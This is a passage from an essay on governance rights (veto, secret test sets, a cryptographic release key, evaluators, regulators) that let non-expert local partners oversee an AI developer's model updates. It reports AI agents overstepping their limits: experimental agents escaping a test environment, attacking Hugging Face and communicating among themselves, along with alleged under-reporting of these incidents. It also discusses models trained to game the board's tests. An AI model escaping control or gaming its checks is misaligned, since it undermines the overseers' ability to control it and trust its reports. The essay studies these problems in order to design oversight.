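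Renting would make the telephone company depend on another supplier. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, because demand had overwhelmed its servers (Krywko, 2026, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If the model's weights are published, though, the company could switch hosts and keep the same model, which it couldn't do with a closed one. Some countries may face pressure to avoid Chinese models, in which case Ergo's six-month lag is the relevant one.

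Open models have therefore weakened the fifth premise considerably. In the invented example, the telephone company would lose $4.8 million by leaving without a replacement but $1.8 million with one, which is less than the developer's loss of $2.4 million. A partner with simple needs gains most. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts growing use of open models for repetitive automated tasks, and questions about tariffs and unpaid bills are fairly repetitive. A government that wants the best available model for difficult analysis would give up more by leaving.

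### What a departing partner keeps

The model is only part of what the telephone company would have to replace, and the rest depends heavily on what it has kept.

The telephone company's recordings and transcripts are the most useful things for it to keep, because it can use them to fine-tune any model. The developer keeps what its model has learned from them, unless the exit terms require it to delete that version of the model. If the telephone company handed over its only copies, or let the developer own the transcripts, it would have to repeat years of work.

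A set of rural test calls would be nearly as valuable. The company could use it to test each new open model and know before a dispute how much worse the replacement would be. Showing the developer the results might also win a concession, because the developer would then think the company more likely to leave. Staff who have helped with fine-tuning could do the same work on another model, unless the developer hires them first.

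The tuned weights may be less useful than they seem. A complete copy, with a licence to use it, would keep the assistant running while the company built a replacement. But if the developer tuned the model with LoRA, the company might receive just the small set of added numbers, which work only with the original model. With trained staff and transcripts, the company could reproduce most of the tuning on an open model.

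When the telephone company leaves, it also loses whatever say it had over the developer's model. If the developer's own app remains available in the country, rural callers may keep using a version that mishears them, and the company will no longer have a vote on it.

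## Rights that do not depend on equal expertise

A telephone company that stays in the speech venture keeps its vote, but the vote is of little use if only engineers as good as the developer's can exercise it. Several useful rights require far less skill than that, which is the best reply to the sceptic. The company would need engineers to fine-tune a model, but without them it can still withhold its signature, play farmers' calls to a new version or hire someone who can examine the weights.

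The telephone company has to secure these rights in the founding agreement while the developer still needs the company's recordings and licence. The rights counter different premises of the sceptical argument, and a determined developer could get around any one of them.

### Deciding what needs a vote

A reserved matter is a decision that neither partner may take without the other's consent. Making fine-tuning a reserved matter answers the second premise, at least on paper, because the developer no longer chooses which changes to bring to the board. The agreement needs a threshold that a non-engineer can apply. A threshold of "significant changes to the model" would leave the developer to judge what is significant. A better rule would cover any change to the assistant's weights or standing instructions, and any new use of the local recordings for training. The rule on recordings would involve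 the board before the engineers had chosen the data and the reward.

In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California as it turned its business into a for-profit company under a nonprofit's control. The agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), sets both clear and vague thresholds for the nonprofit's approval. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets, among other actions. People can tell that a company has changed its stated mission without understanding AI. The memorandum also promises a nonprofit committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase, so outsiders don't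 know what the committee may approve.

Even a clear threshold can miss changes, because the developer could leave the weights alone and alter a separate program that rewrites answers before callers hear them. Widening the rule to cover everything would send the board so many trivial changes that its members would stop reading them.

The agreement must also specify what happens when the board doesn't agree. In the speech venture, a 4–4 vote blocks a version, so refusal is the default. Under the opposite rule, a version goes ahead unless the board votes it down within, say, ten days. Refusal by default addresses the first premise because the members' confusion then delays the developer, whereas it helps the developer when silence means approval. But even when refusal is the default, members may get tired of delaying versions and approve whatever the developer calls urgent.

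### Tests and testers the developer doesn't choose

A secret test set counters the first two premises for common faults. The local members collect calls from the regions, have dialect speakers transcribe them, and keep the recordings and transcripts from the developer. When a new version arrives, they play it a sample of the calls over ordinary phone lines and count the mistakes. The agreement can set a pass mark, like the contract targets that seem to have protected DailyProduct's Chinese parent.

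The test calls stop being secret once they are used, because each one reaches the developer's servers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to a model. The telephone company could ask for the same term, but it would struggle to check that the developer had complied. Using each call only once is safer, but with five updates a year and about 880 calls per test, that means transcribing about 4,400 new calls a year. The test would still miss any fault that nobody thought to include.

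The members need evaluators to find hidden or rare faults. Evaluators answer the first premise by supplying the skill that the members lack. The California memorandum gives the attorney general "sole discretion" to hire experts and requires OpenAI's nonprofit to pay their reasonable costs. This provision covers reviews of a few corporate changes, such as a change of control, but not reviews of models. The speech venture could adapt the arrangement by letting the local members choose an evaluator for each new version and paying for the evaluation itself.

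OpenAI also has its own programme for outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes on-site work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest. These organisations probably know more about testing models than anyone the telephone company could recruit, but a local partner has no evident way to make them spend a week on rural speech.

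Independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A telephone company that disqualified anyone with such a contract might rule out most people with relevant experience, but if it ignored these contracts, it might hire someone hoping for more work from the developer.

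### The release key

A release key answers the third premise, that whoever runs the servers can act despite a refusal. The key is a secret number with which the local members sign the versions they approve. It could work like this:

1. The developer submits a complete package containing the weights, the standing instructions and the program that runs them.
2. A computer reduces the package to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one weight.
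3. If the board approves the package, the local members sign the fingerprint with their key.
4. The servers check the signature before loading the package and reject anything unsigned.
5. Special hardware in the servers certifies which package is running, and the telephone network connects callers only to servers with a valid certificate.

Without the last step, the developer could remove the check from its own servers. Allen and colleagues explain that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker has only a negligible chance of forging such a certificate, but they caution that trusted hardware comes with important provisos. They also find that mainstream AI has not really adopted the decentralised governance that people have built with these tools. A release key for a joint board is therefore a proposal to combine existing tools, and no AI joint venture is publicly known to use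 one.

The key can fail even if the cryptography works. A signature proves only that the members approved a version, not that the version is good. At Arm China, an executive who held the company seal defied the directors, and a local appointee who held the key alone could do the same. Splitting the key can reduce this risk, for example by requiring any three of the four local members to act together to use it.

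### Notice, rollback and exit

A right to notice also answers the second premise. California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to certain changes, and a notice that lacks required information does not count as filed. The speech venture could adopt a similar rule, with the waiting period starting only once the developer had supplied the test results, a description of the training data and a list of changes. With five updates a year, a 21-day wait would take up 29% of the time between versions. Urgent repairs would need an exception, and the developer might try to use it for every update. The agreement could let a repair go out at once but make it lapse after two weeks without a vote.

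A right to roll back lets the members return callers to the last approved version. This weakens the first premise, because members can act on what callers tell them without knowing why the new version misbehaves. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run, and the members have to accept its faults, including any security hole that the newer version fixed.

Exit terms address the fourth and fifth premises. They could guarantee the telephone company the recordings, transcripts and licensed copy of the tuned weights it would need after leaving, and require the developer to delete any version trained on the recordings. A period of continued service can matter as much. In the earlier invented example, leaving without a replacement ready cost the company $1.8 million, more than the $1.2 million at stake in the dispute. That loss included $800,000 of income missed during the four months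 it took to build a replacement. If the developer had to keep the assistant running for those months, leaving would cost $1 million, less than the amount in dispute, and the threat to leave would work.

Such terms are hard to enforce. A developer with a grudge might provide poor service for four months, and an outsider can't easily confirm that the developer has deleted a model.

### Three boards compared

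As before, a board's chance of stopping a harmful version is the product of the chances of each step. Detection and refusal now count separately, because members who notice the harm may still fail to refuse in time:

told × detected × refused × obeyed

The following illustrative numbers compare a board that can only advise, one whose silence counts as approval, and one whose silence counts as refusal and whose local members hold a release key.

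| Design | Developer tells the board | Members detect the harm | Members refuse in time | Developer obeys | Harmful versions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | 60% | 40% | 80% | 30% | 6% |
| Veto, approval by default | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Veto, refusal by default, release key | 95% | 40% | 90% | 95% | 32% |

Board members are equally good at detecting harm in all three designs. Advisory members object readily because objecting has few consequences for them, but the developer usually ignores them. When the board's silence counts as approval, some objections arrive too late. When the board holds the signing key, the developer has to submit nearly every version, because unsigned versions don't reach callers. The board with the key stops more than five times as many harmful versions as the advisory board, although its members know no more about AI. This result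 depends on assuming that the key works nearly every time.

The most important factor depends on the design. For the advisory board, it is whether the developer obeys. That board would stop 19% of harmful versions if the developer always obeyed, compared with 14% if its members always detected the harm. In the other two designs, detection matters most. The board with the key would stop 81% of harmful versions if detection were perfect, but at most 36% if any other single factor were perfect.

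Spending on evaluators therefore stops more harmful versions once the members can enforce a refusal. If evaluators raised detection from 40% to 70%, the share of harmful versions stopped would rise from 6% to 10% with the advisory board and from 32% to 57% with the board that holds the key. A local partner with limited bargaining power should probably secure the veto and the key first, and then spend on tests.

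These chances aren't independent, since better detection gives the developer more reason to hide harmful versions. This is another argument for the key, which makes hiding a version harder.

### Public authority in place of expertise

Governments regularly constrain companies whose technology their officials could not build. In April 2021, a state-owned firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with one of three board seats, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was a part-owner of the firm. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* reported that the new director was a government official.

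People call such stakes golden shares because they carry rights out of proportion to their size. The law scholar Angela Zhang says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the golden shares in ByteDance and the social media company Sina let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content more directly. NZ Herald reports that the government's rights are unclear in many other deals.

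An official can tell a company which subjects to avoid without understanding its recommendation algorithm. But one director in three can't outvote the others, and ByteDance would have had reason to listen to its regulator even without selling the state a stake. The board seat probably gives the state earlier information and a convenient place to object, but the state's influence comes from what it can do to the company outside the boardroom. A telephone company with the same 1% stake and board seat would have much less influence.

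The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over OpenAI because they supervise charities, and OpenAI had begun as one. In return for their not objecting to its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI kept its Safety and Security Committee with the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board but receives the information its directors regularly get. A San Francisco court settles disputes under the California memorandum.

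There is some evidence that this committee constrains OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. Its requests for more data had also held up other releases, and Kolter recalled no pushback. This suggests that OpenAI generally obeys the committee, although Kolter has not said publicly how badly the company wanted to release those models on time. Kolter is also a computer scientist, so the case is weak evidence of what a board of laypeople could achieve.

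The weaker point seems to be how much the committee is told. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating with each other in May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and it found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff. The power to halt a release also helped little, because the agents did the damage during testing. A speech venture whose board could decide only on releases would have the same gap.

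California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are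 true, even a state with subpoenas can have trouble getting a full account from a developer.

The European Commission has the widest powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the Act lets it evaluate a model and appoint experts to do so, and *Article 93* lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission's access can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything the provider's own employees can see. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on first evidence of an infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

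The Commission has not publicly used its stronger powers yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents hacked other organisations. Formal proceedings might open in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents.

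The Commission would probably not be interested in a model that misrecognizes farmers' speech, because it evaluates models to check compliance with the Act or to investigate risks on a European scale. A telephone company in the EU might still be heard as a "downstream provider", a company that builds a product on someone else's model. If its complaint started proceedings, the Commission would have to let the company give its views before closing the proceedings.

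Outside the EU, a smaller country could write the board's rights into the licence for the assistant. A developer that ignored a refusal would then put its whole business in that country at risk, and the regulator would only have to show that the board's members had refused, not that they were right. The regulator would still need the will to act, and a minister who had just announced the developer's new data centre might prefer to overlook a breach.

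### Objections to a strong local veto

A strong veto blocks good versions as well as bad ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 versions are harmful. The board with the release key stops six or seven of them. If it also fails to approve 15% of the 80 good versions, it blocks 12 improvements. The veto is then worthwhile only if the harm from a bad version is nearly twice the benefit from a good one. With evaluators, the board would stop about 11 harmful versions, and if wrongful refusals fell to 5%, it would block only four good ones.

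Local members could also delay a harmless version to extract a higher fee. The agreement could limit this by sending deadlocks to an independent evaluator, who would decide only whether the version had passed the agreed tests. The current version would stay in service until the evaluator decided. This arrangement would give the evaluator considerable power, and disputes about matters outside the tests would remain deadlocked.

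A developer might train its models to pass the board's tests. This helps the members if the test calls resemble real ones, but a model could also pass through luck or tricks. Suppose the pass mark is a 9% error rate, and the developer has 20 versions that each mishear 10% of rural calls. In a test of 880 calls, each version has about a 17% chance of passing by luck. If the developer could submit all 20, and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 98% of the time. Retesting the winner on fresh calls would bring the chance of a false pass back to about 17%, and limiting submissions would also help.

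Board members may come to side with the developer because they depend on its staff for explanations, travel to its offices and may hope to work there. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar problem, because most of its directors also govern the company they are meant to supervise. According to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of its 11 directors sit solely on the nonprofit's board. The second of these, Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline in the California memorandum. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors appointed in 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

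*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law would stop a company from abolishing its committee, but the members could still identify with management. The speech venture could bar its local members from taking the developer's money during their terms and for some years afterwards. Fixed terms would also help, although each departing member would take some hard-won knowledge with them.

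Even members who stay independent of the developer may not represent the people affected. The telephone company might accept a version that mishears villagers if it earns more from the capital. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that decisions throughout a model's development, including whether to build it at all, should take account of everyone affected. Where people lack the expertise to take part directly, civil society groups or regulators could represent them. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group gets, so that technical arguments don't override public input. Their proposal is conceptual and doesn't show how such a council would work when a developer is in a hurry. A modest step would be to let a farmers' association choose some of the test calls and set their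 pass mark.

The hardest objection is that the same rights would help a censor. In 2016, according to NZ Herald, China's media regulator advised state groups taking these special shares to demand a board seat and the right to review content. A ministry in the telephone company's place could fill its secret test set with political questions and refuse every version that answered them accurately, and the release key would enforce those refusals as reliably as it enforced refusals over rural speech. In the UAE, where the government reportedly hopes for a chatbot that follows its political line, a stronger local veto might well make the model less truthful.

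The founders could limit the grounds for refusal to listed faults, such as mishearing callers or giving dangerous advice, and publish each refusal with its reasons. They could also let the local members block a change but not order one. This would only partly limit a censor, because a developer that needs approval will learn what the members want without an order. The outcome then depends partly on which changes the developer would refuse to make, and whether it would leave the country over them. Voting rules that give a local partner enough power to protect rural callers will sometimes also give it enough power to silence them.
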